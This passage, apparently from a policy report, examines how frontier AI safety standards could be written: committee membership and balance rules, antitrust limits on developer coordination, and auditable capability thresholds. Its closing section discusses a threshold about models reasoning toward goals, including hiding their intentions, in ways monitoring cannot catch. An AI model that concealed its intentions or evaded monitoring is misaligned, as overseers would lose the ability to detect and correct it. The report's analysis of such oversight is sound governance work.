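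Frontier AI most resembles gene synthesis in how it can be measured, since in both fields procedures are easier to check than results. Results were easier to check in the chemical industry because the law had created a public record of emissions, which King and Lenox could use to test the industry's claims without relying on members' own reports. A compulsory record of AI incidents would give researchers something similar, though it would miss dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

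Frontier AI may be starting slightly ahead of the other industries on auditing. None of the three industry codes came with regular outside checks. The chemical industry took 14 years to get them, and the oil industry took 20. The signatories of the White House accord have already promised outside auditors, though those auditors will have no equivalent of ISO 14001 to audit against.

Accidents seem to have mattered most where a draft was ready. After Deepwater Horizon, a proposal to make four elements compulsory became a rule covering the whole of a document that the API had written years before. After the Hugging Face attack, governments had no comparable industry text to adopt. Officials will probably use whatever text exists after a serious accident, and they may not have time to improve it. That is a good reason to finish a draft soon, even an imperfect one, and to write it carefully.

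The API wrote Recommended Practice 75 because a regulator had made clear that it would write its own rules if the API did not. Frontier developers face less pressure from Washington, where the White House has reportedly left it to them to act first. California and the European Union apply some pressure, but mainly on developers to have a framework and disclose it.

The comparison with Responsible Care is limited because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with many chemical companies outside it, but the same kind of study couldn't show that a frontier AI standard worked, even if it did. Each absence would also be more serious. If a company the size of Meta stayed out, a large part of the industry would be outside the rules. However, auditors could realistically visit every frontier developer several times a year, which would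 be difficult with thousands of chemical plants.

A bigger difference is that AI changes faster than offshore drilling did. Offshore platforms in 2010 still had most of the hazards that Recommended Practice 75 addressed in 1993. A frontier AI standard that took 17 years, or even four, would apply to models very different from those its drafters had tested. Gene synthesis already has a milder version of this problem because AI tools have weakened a screening rule that suited the technology of 2010.

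People in the chemical and oil industries could agree on what counted as a toxic release or a spill, even when they disagreed about how to prevent one. Frontier developers still disagree on what counts as "significant" help with a weapon. HHS avoided a similar dispute by borrowing legal lists of pathogens, but governments have no equivalent list of dangerous AI capabilities, so a committee would have to write one and keep it current. The gene synthesis consortium has a workable arrangement, keeping its pathogen database separate from its protocol, which has required annual updates to the database since 2017.

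## Filling the committee: who takes part and who does not

A committee that wants to list dangerous AI capabilities needs members who have tested models for them. Most people with that experience work for a few developers or for government institutes. Large technology companies are well represented on the committees that write AI standards, and some, such as Microsoft and Google, publish frontier safety frameworks. But the committees' public records seldom show whether a company sends anyone who writes or applies its framework.

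### What the membership lists show

In April 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of its AI committee, listed 42 participants. They included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, IBM, five federal bodies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were not on the list. A later page, INCITS's *AI*, names a Google employee as the committee's vice chair, so Google may have joined after April 2024, or the list may have been incomplete. Other developers could also have joined since then, and INCITS restricts access to the committee's annual report.

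OpenAI said in June 2026 that it now participates in SC 42 and in NIST's AI consortium, but it did not say how many people it sends or from which teams. Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, were among the consortium's first members, according to NIST (2024). The consortium gives NIST technical advice but does not vote on standards.

More is known about JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whose colleagues said so. It also counted the members of three national "mirror committees", which decide how their countries vote.

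| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 38%, plus 17% from consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Fewer organisations than branches of Philips |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on JTC 21, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies have less reason to attend, because the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, while a separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.

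Corporate Europe Observatory's count relies mostly on LinkedIn profiles. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee's membership at more than 300, so the count misses more than half the members. The European Commission cites an internal questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The results are on a closed platform, and the Commission does not give the response rate. The two results may differ partly because of how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 55 per cent combines corporations and consultancies. Without the consultancies, the corporate share is 38 per cent, and the consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire.

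Outsiders cannot determine which organisations take part, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish members' affiliations. Under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who else attended a meeting or where those people work. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that the secrecy of the committee's composition and minutes remained an important issue, and asked to meet Commission officials about it.

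American rules are more open. An interested party can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of everyone on the body that votes on an American National Standard. The engineering association IEEE goes further and publishes the affiliations of the members of its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)*. However, several members list their affiliation as "Self", so readers can't tell who pays for their time.

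Membership figures also show little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. One knowledgeable person with time to draft could therefore influence the text more than a dozen who only attend.

### Why developers' safety staff stay away

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report interviewing 50 experts on AI standards for a study of fairness in language models. Several interviewees said that large technology companies were a major influence, but that OpenAI and some other advanced AI developers were largely absent. OpenAI's June statement suggests this is changing, though attending meetings is a smaller commitment than drafting standards.

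Interviewees thought these developers had little time or incentive to learn the procedures, and no tradition of using them. Internet companies needed common standards so that their products would connect, but a language model works without a standard on catastrophic risk. A developer therefore gains little commercially by helping to write one, at least until a customer or a law requires one. Developers can also work through the Frontier Model Forum, which moves faster.

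Fees are unlikely to keep the largest developers away. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are all platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which supports common software for AI agents (Linux Foundation, 2025). Founding platinum membership costs $350,000, according to Willison (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation*. An Anthropic engineer also chairs the foundation's technical committee, whose members include staff from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (AAIF). The companies clearly benefit, because common software lets each company's agents connect to other companies' tools.

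Time is a more serious obstacle. An ISO standard can take years, and a safety researcher who follows one from start to finish may see several generations of models released. Confidentiality also makes the work harder. CEN and CENELEC tell members not to circulate working documents outside the bodies involved, which would make it awkward to ask colleagues whether a proposed test is sound. The researcher may also be unable to share the most relevant test results with the committee, because they are commercially sensitive or would help an attacker.

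### Why outsiders struggle to take part

Civil society groups and academics face many of the same obstacles with far less money. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents alone had taken nine months. Participants usually pay for their own travel, and academics may get little professional credit for writing a clause in a standard.

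Representation also costs more when the work is spread across several committees. A large company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. A small organisation may manage to join one, and would have to double its effort to follow both JTC 21 and SC 42. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000. These grants have to cover all their standards work, not just AI. None of the four has a vote in JTC 21, although the small-business group leads the working group for the risk management standard.

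SaferAI has dealt with these barriers by having a specialist take on drafting roles. Z/Yen lists James Gealy as co-editor of the European AI risk management standard, as well as his two SC 42 projects. An editor prepares the text that everyone else discusses, so this gives a small non-profit more influence than ordinary committee membership would. It also makes outside expertise on frontier risk depend heavily on one person.

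The AI Standards Hub, a British programme led by the Alan Turing Institute, tries to reach people who will never join a committee. In a pilot, it invited a wider group to comment on draft standards and passed their comments to the committees. This lets academics contribute without learning the procedure. But some of the civil society representatives whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that anything short of full participation would bring real influence. Commenters are not present to argue for their comments, which the committee can ignore.

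Wider participation can also delay agreement. Some interviewees complained that new members who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Steady funding for a few outsiders would probably do more good than inviting many.

### ANSI's rules, with a committee of 21

ANSI (2025) sets the minimum rules for any American National Standard, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that they remained in force unchanged. Three of them govern who takes part:

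- **Openness.** Anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects can take part. The developer of the standard cannot impose undue financial barriers or make a vote conditional on membership of an organisation.
- **Dominance.** No single interest category, person or organisation may use superior strength or influence to keep other views from a fair hearing. Nobody has to test for this unless an affected party complains in writing.
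- **Balance.** The process should include a range of interests. Historically, no interest category could make up more than one-third of the voting body for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other standard.

Suppose a committee has 21 voting members, of whom nine are producers (here, the AI developers), six are users and six belong to a "general interest" category. This is acceptable for an ordinary standard, because nine is less than a majority. For a safety standard, no category may hold more than a third of the seats, which is seven here, so the committee has two producers too many. Removing two producers would not be enough, because seven out of 19 is still more than a third. The committee could replace two producers with members from other categories, but with only three categories, each would then need exactly seven seats.

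More categories make the limit easier to meet:

| Category | Seats |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 7 |
| Business customers | 5 |
| Government agencies | 3 |
| Testing and audit firms | 3 |
| Academics and civil society | 3 |

Under ANSI's example of a voting rule, a majority of members must vote and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve. If all seven developers opposed a strict clause on outside testing and everyone else supported it, the clause would pass by 14 to 7, exactly two-thirds. If one customer joined the developers, support would fall to 13 out of 21, or 62 per cent, and the clause would fail. It would also fail if that customer abstained, because 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent. Even on a balanced committee, the developers could therefore block a clause by voting together if one other member opposed it or abstained.

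If INCITS does not treat its frontier project as safety-related, developers could hold ten of the 21 seats and block a clause on their own.

The categories are also open to argument. A cloud company that builds its own models and sells access to someone else's could be a producer or a user. ANSI normally classifies consultants by their sponsors' interests, and forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rule. It noted when explaining a rule change that even when individuals take part for their technical knowledge, "someone is paying for their participation". Companies can also pack a vote, as a maker of steel conduit did in the Allied Tube case by recruiting people to vote against a rival product made of plastic.

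The balance rule has two weaknesses that matter for frontier AI. If a committee lacks balance and has no approved alternative formula, the rule requires it to reach out to the missing groups but does not require it to recruit them. The test also applies to the body that votes, which may not be the one that drafts. According to INCITS's *Committees*, its Executive Board gives final approval to all its standards. In May 2024, INCITS's *EB* listed a board chair from Microsoft and a vice chair from Amazon Web Services. Developers could therefore fill most of a drafting group while the board above it met the one-third limit. An outsider could still complain of dominance, since the dominance rule covers the whole process, but would have to know what had happened in the drafting group.

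### Too little knowledge or too much control

A committee can fail because it lacks the developers' knowledge or because the developers control it.

| | Missing knowledge | Developer control |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result | Requirements that are vague or do not suit frontier models | Requirements that the companies already meet |
| Signs | Sections left open for want of expertise; no member who has run a frontier evaluation; developers ignore the draft | A company policy becomes the first draft; delegates from different countries share an employer; requirements turn into recommendations |
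| Remedies | Experts from safety institutes; links with technical groups; narrower tasks for developers' staff | Disclosure of employers and funding; grants for outsiders; independent editors; outside review of drafts |

JTC 21 has shown signs of both. Davenport, who leads the relevant working group, asks in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* for more input on how to manage datasets and marks a section on measures of bias "help welcomed". So even a committee with hundreds of members can lack people to write a technical clause. One expert also told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

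The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, shows company influence and its limits more clearly. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both committees. JTC 21's editor for this work was a Microsoft employee who had also edited the ISO text. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 then went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but the outcome suggests that an outside authority with its own experts can stop a committee from adopting an unsuitable text. INCITS has no equivalent reviewer for frontier AI.

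Several proposals for supplying the missing knowledge would spare safety researchers from sitting through the whole process. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes using the institutes' own technical staff. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, already contributes to SC 42's document on testing language models, and two other ISO documents on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples. Researchers can help MLCommons design a test without joining ISO. Roberts and Ziosi favour this division of labour, in which standards bodies write stable, high-level rules and faster organisations write the detailed specifications. They found that the standards bodies' links with safety institutes seemed weak. The Appia Foundation could take on some of the detailed work. Its founding supporters include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, though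 Linux Foundation (2026) does not list Anthropic.

Rules meant to limit industry influence can also deprive a committee of expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted CEN and CENELEC to adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups. The Commission refused because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. It was probably right about exclusion, but that doesn't justify keeping members' employers secret. If employers were disclosed, other members could allow for a company's interests when judging its arguments, and still use the information in them.

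The INCITS project could suffer from both failures at once. It starts from the developers' own processes, and if few of the people who carry them out attend, the other members will have hardly anyone to ask how well the processes work. They might then approve the companies' text largely on trust. An interested party could start by asking INCITS for the names, affiliations and interest categories of the voting members, and asking whether anyone in the drafting group has run a frontier evaluation.

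## Drafting together without breaking competition law

The companies that would write a frontier AI standard mostly compete with one another, and competition law limits what competitors can agree on. A committee that decides when a model is too dangerous to release also decides when its members may sell their products. Standards committees in other industries routinely do similar work lawfully, but companies and standards bodies have lost expensive lawsuits after a member used a standard against a rival.

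### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are generally illegal *per se*. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court does not consider whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making products easier to compare. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement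 could have achieved the same benefit.

Courts usually judge a restriction under the rule of reason if a lawful joint project reasonably needs it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of Together for Sustainability, in which more than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers. If the companies simply agreed on the prices they would pay those suppliers, they would probably break the law.

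Courts normally apply the rule of reason to standards too, but safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can make exceptions. Developers could therefore defend a common test by arguing that it helps customers compare models. They would have trouble defending it on the ground that competition itself makes AI dangerous, although several of them believe this.

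The stakes are high because a company or consumer who wins an antitrust suit can normally recover three times the loss, plus legal costs.

### A packed vote and a misused interpretation

In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to attend the annual meeting and vote against plastic. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and their organisers directed the voting by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

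The association concluded that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them, but a jury awarded the plastic manufacturer, Indian Head, $3.8 million before damages were tripled. Allied Tube argued that its conduct was protected as lobbying because so many governments adopted the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because a private association whose members have money at stake cannot be treated as a legislature.

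The second case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned how an existing standard was interpreted. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. A vice-president of Hydrolevel's main competitor was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, even though the men were volunteers and the society had gained nothing from their actions.

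*Hydrolevel* is probably the more useful warning for frontier AI, because many clauses would need interpretation. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that gives "significant" help with a biological weapon, and a customer asked whether a particular model qualified. If an employee of a rival developer wrote the answer, the standards body could be liable for it. Balance rules for committees help prevent packed votes, but they do little about an interpretation that two people write between meetings. The standards body could reduce that risk by excluding competitors from such decisions and publishing each interpretation with its reasons.

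### What the 2004 law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies that do research or production together. A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, extended some of this protection to standards bodies. A court must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. The body can also limit its liability to actual damages by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work. The notice must name the body and describe the nature and scope of its activity.

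To qualify, a body needs procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. ANSI's rules require much the same, so INCITS would probably qualify. SAFA, the developers' own planned body, probably would not if its founders wrote the rules alone.

The companies on the committee do not get this protection. Congress excluded participants from its definition of a standards body and preserved the full liability of those whose business is likely to benefit directly from the work. If a small developer proved that a standard had unlawfully cost it $10 million, a standards body that had filed its notice would owe at most $10 million, plus interest and costs, but the large developers that took part could still owe $30 million.

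Companies can get some protection of their own through the older part of the Act, which applies to joint research ventures. Developers that built a biosecurity test together might be able to register the project as one. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, so it would not cover a promise to train smaller models. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed proposals to slow AI development, calls the Act's protection "only partial".

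### Letters and guidance from the enforcers

A company or standards body that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. It describes its plan in writing, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A committee could submit a draft release threshold before voting on it, which would give the department a more specific plan to judge than a general request for permission would.

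A letter does not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, and the department can change its mind. In a 2015 letter, it said it did not intend to challenge IEEE's new policy on patents in standards. In 2020, under a different administration, it withdrew much of its support in a supplement to that letter.

The closest guidance is a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about threats, such as signs of a particular attack. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. Antitrust lawyers writing on Mondaq consider the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but doubt that it settles anything about release dates or the pace of development.

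More general guidance has been missing since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for views on new guidelines but did not say whether or when they would issue any (Amato, 2026, *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments*). The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much with a standard, because the general safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and a committee that included most frontier developers would almost certainly exceed that.

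### European rules on standards

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standardisation agreement normally raises no problem if it meets four conditions:

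- anyone in the affected market can take part;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
- anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard from SC 42 or a European standards body could meet these conditions fairly easily. A private body that required its members to follow its rules would fail the third. That would not make the rules illegal, but the Commission would look at how they affected competition. An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves enough competition. This may give European developers a little more room than American ones to defend an agreement on safety grounds.

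In 2021 the Commission ruled on technical meetings that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held about AdBlue, a fluid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. It did not object to their standardising the filler neck of the tank or discussing the quality of the fluid. But it found that they had also agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, and it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A committee on AI safeguards can likewise agree on a minimum, but its members should not promise one another to do no more than that.

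### The waiver request

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, made these questions a public dispute. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments later seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which a company can do without consulting its rivals. But Amodei wrote that for developers to coordinate, the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

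FTC chair Andrew Ferguson answered three days later. Speaking for himself, he told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He thought companies asking for both wanted barriers against new competitors. Cohere's chief executive had made a similar objection two days earlier.

Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On September 17, he said that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He also offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, but said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption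 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes it as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations.

Two of the Biden administration's enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, partly agreed, saying the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

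The two sides were partly talking about different things. Kanter and Lehane were right that companies can discuss threats and test methods without a waiver. But Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, and no official said that competitors could agree on such limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts in November, found that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One thought that a standards organisation might be able to address safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

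An agency can issue guidance that courts may find persuasive, but only Congress can grant the strongest protection, an exemption from private lawsuits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, a person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that it had been added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. As described, the exemption would help with incident reporting but would not protect an agreement on when to release models.

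The agencies do not appear to have issued antitrust guidance on AI safety between October and early December. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on December 3, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as covering how companies control their own use of AI and comply with existing law. Woodward's view may not last, since President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the antitrust division.

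### When a safety standard becomes a limit on output

A safety standard sets a condition for selling a product. Any company that meets the condition can sell as much as it likes, as soon as it likes, so companies can compete to meet it sooner or more cheaply. An agreement to limit output restricts how much companies sell, or how soon, no matter how safe their products are. For example, a rule that outsiders must test each model before release might delay a release by a month, but the delay has a purpose that a court can examine. A rule that developers must wait six months between models, whatever the tests find, is much closer to a limit on output.

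The distinction is hard to maintain when nobody can meet the condition. Suppose a committee requires any model capable of unaided cyberattacks to have safeguards that block 99 per cent of attempts at misuse. If two developers can already do this, the others have a target to work towards. If no safeguard comes close, the requirement stops every release of such a model, and a plaintiff could argue that the members intended this. Amodei's idea of capability checkpoints, which a model would have to pass before its developer could continue, raises the same problem. The committee would have a stronger defence if it had evidence for the 99 per cent figure and had set a date for reviewing it.

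Developers can agree on how to measure a danger and still decide separately whether to release a model. If they promise one another not to release it, they give up some of the competition that the Sherman Act protects.

### Five clauses, from low to high risk

The ratings below are inferences from the cases and from what officials have said. They assume an open committee in the United States with no special exemption.

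| Clause | Sample wording | Antitrust risk | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | A developer shall run the listed cyber test and record its settings and results | Low | A test that favours one company's model |
| Incident reporting | A developer shall report a loss of control to a named body within 72 hours | Low, if reports contain no business plans | Rivals learn about unreleased models |
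| Minimum safeguard | A developer shall apply at least the listed controls to its model weights | Moderate | Costs that exclude smaller companies, or a minimum that becomes a maximum |
| Common release threshold | A developer shall not release a model above a set test score without the listed safeguards | High | Competitors decide when a rival can sell |
| Joint slowdown | No developer shall exceed a set amount of training compute before a set date | Very high | A court treats it as a limit on output |

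A shared test method lets customers compare models and leaves each company free to decide how to act on the results. The committee should still be able to explain why it chose that test over others, especially if its members' models do well on it. Developers do not need to see one another's scores before release, since an independent tester can hold them.

Incident reports about attacks and failures resemble the cybersecurity information that the 2014 statement covered, but a careless report could reveal what a company is training or when it plans to release it. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived claims that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through shared software. The court gave weight to allegations that each casino knew its rivals were also supplying private data. A body that collects AI incident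 reports could avoid similar suspicion by removing commercial details before passing the reports on.

A minimum safeguard clause would require every developer to pay for the same controls, which large companies can afford more easily. A committee could make the clause fairer by accepting any measure that protects the model weights equally well. The committee could also state that companies may go further, which would distinguish the clause from the conduct in the AdBlue case.

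**Common release threshold.** People who ask for a common safety standard often mean this clause. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if an open committee had set the threshold based on published evidence. But as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can reach the market. The risk rises further if members press cloud companies or customers to refuse models that do not conform. It would be safer for the standard to define the threshold and the evidence a developer must publish, and to let each developer decide whether to release its model.

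**Joint slowdown.** A court would be most likely to treat this clause as illegal *per se*. Holland & Knight thinks that even a strong safety argument would probably not save an agreement that a court had put in that category. It contrasts such an agreement with one in which companies invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. Each developer can slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in August 2026.

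Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued over an alleged joint slowdown. Their class action, filed in California on September 18, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal agreement, mostly on the day Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

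The plaintiffs' case is difficult because public support for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out, and they would also have to show that the agreement had harmed them. The Legal 500 notes that another judge dismissed claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search products would otherwise have existed. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers wary of sending staff to a committee, and minutes that mention release dates would strengthen such a case.

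Developers that want a joint slowdown would be safer asking the government to impose one. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even when the companies stand to gain from the law they want. After *Allied Tube*, developers could not count on the same protection if they wrote the slowdown into a private standard and hoped that governments would adopt it later.

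## Writing a capability threshold that an auditor can check

Competition law gives a committee a reason to define a threshold and leave each developer to decide on release. An outsider must then be able to apply the definition. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules for drafting standards, allows only requirements that can be objectively verified. Drafters may not use subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test can confirm it reasonably quickly, and a manufacturer's guarantee does not replace the test. ISO/IEC 17007, which has a 2026 edition, gives further guidance on drafting documents for conformity assessment.

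The British government has also advised AI developers to make thresholds testable enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Few existing thresholds are that testable.

### What two auditors could read differently

The table takes five examples from the developers' frameworks. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and its CB-2 threshold covers new ones. The Google DeepMind wording, which Stelling and colleagues quote, concerns instrumental reasoning. This is a model's ability to work out which intermediate steps, such as hiding its intentions, would serve a goal.

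| Threshold | Key wording | What auditors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Whether the model has to match a specialist in everything or only on one project |
| OpenAI, High cyber | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Which defences make a target reasonably hardened |
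| OpenAI, Critical cyber | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and which ones are critical |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | "effective instrumental reasoning in ways that [cannot] be monitored" | Whose monitoring has to fail, and how often |

The word "significantly" causes the most trouble. One auditor might take it to mean that a model doubles a novice's chance of success, while another might accept any increase that a statistical test can detect, which could be tiny in a very large trial. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has the same problem, since it describes cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

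The CB-1 wording gives no baseline, and even a stated baseline can be hard to reproduce. OpenAI's baseline for measuring help with biological weapons is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. To test against it, a researcher would need a comparison group that used the internet as it was in 2021, without the AI answers and newer publications that a search turns up today.

Thresholds also differ in how they specify the user. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background, but a biology graduate and a civil engineer would probably get very different results in a laboratory. OpenAI's High cyber threshold does not mention a user. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the threshold vague and objects that it depends on "automating" attacks. A model could make human attackers far more effective well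 before it could replace them.

Of the developers, Anthropic has defined its terms most fully, in its CB-2 threshold. The footnotes describe a team using the model with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would need specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The baseline is the best AI models of 2023, and the harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Two auditors would agree on what these terms mean but could still disagree about whether a particular model met the threshold, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it.

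An auditor who had only OpenAI's framework and its September announcement of Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, could not confirm that Astra met the threshold as written. One way to meet the threshold is for a model with tools to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, "without human intervention". The announcement described a model that could do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It didn't mention severity levels or say that the systems were critical, and a person could still intervene occasionally without guiding each step. A public summary need not repeat every condition, and OpenAI chose the stricter classification. But whether a model meets the threshold matters because the framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified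 adequate safeguards. The framework is being rewritten, so the wording may change.

Google DeepMind's wording makes the threshold depend partly on the company's monitoring. If the monitoring improves, a model that was above the threshold could fall below it without changing. That may be sensible for managing risk, but an auditor would have to test the monitoring as well as the model. In the version that Stelling and colleagues examined, the company called its levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

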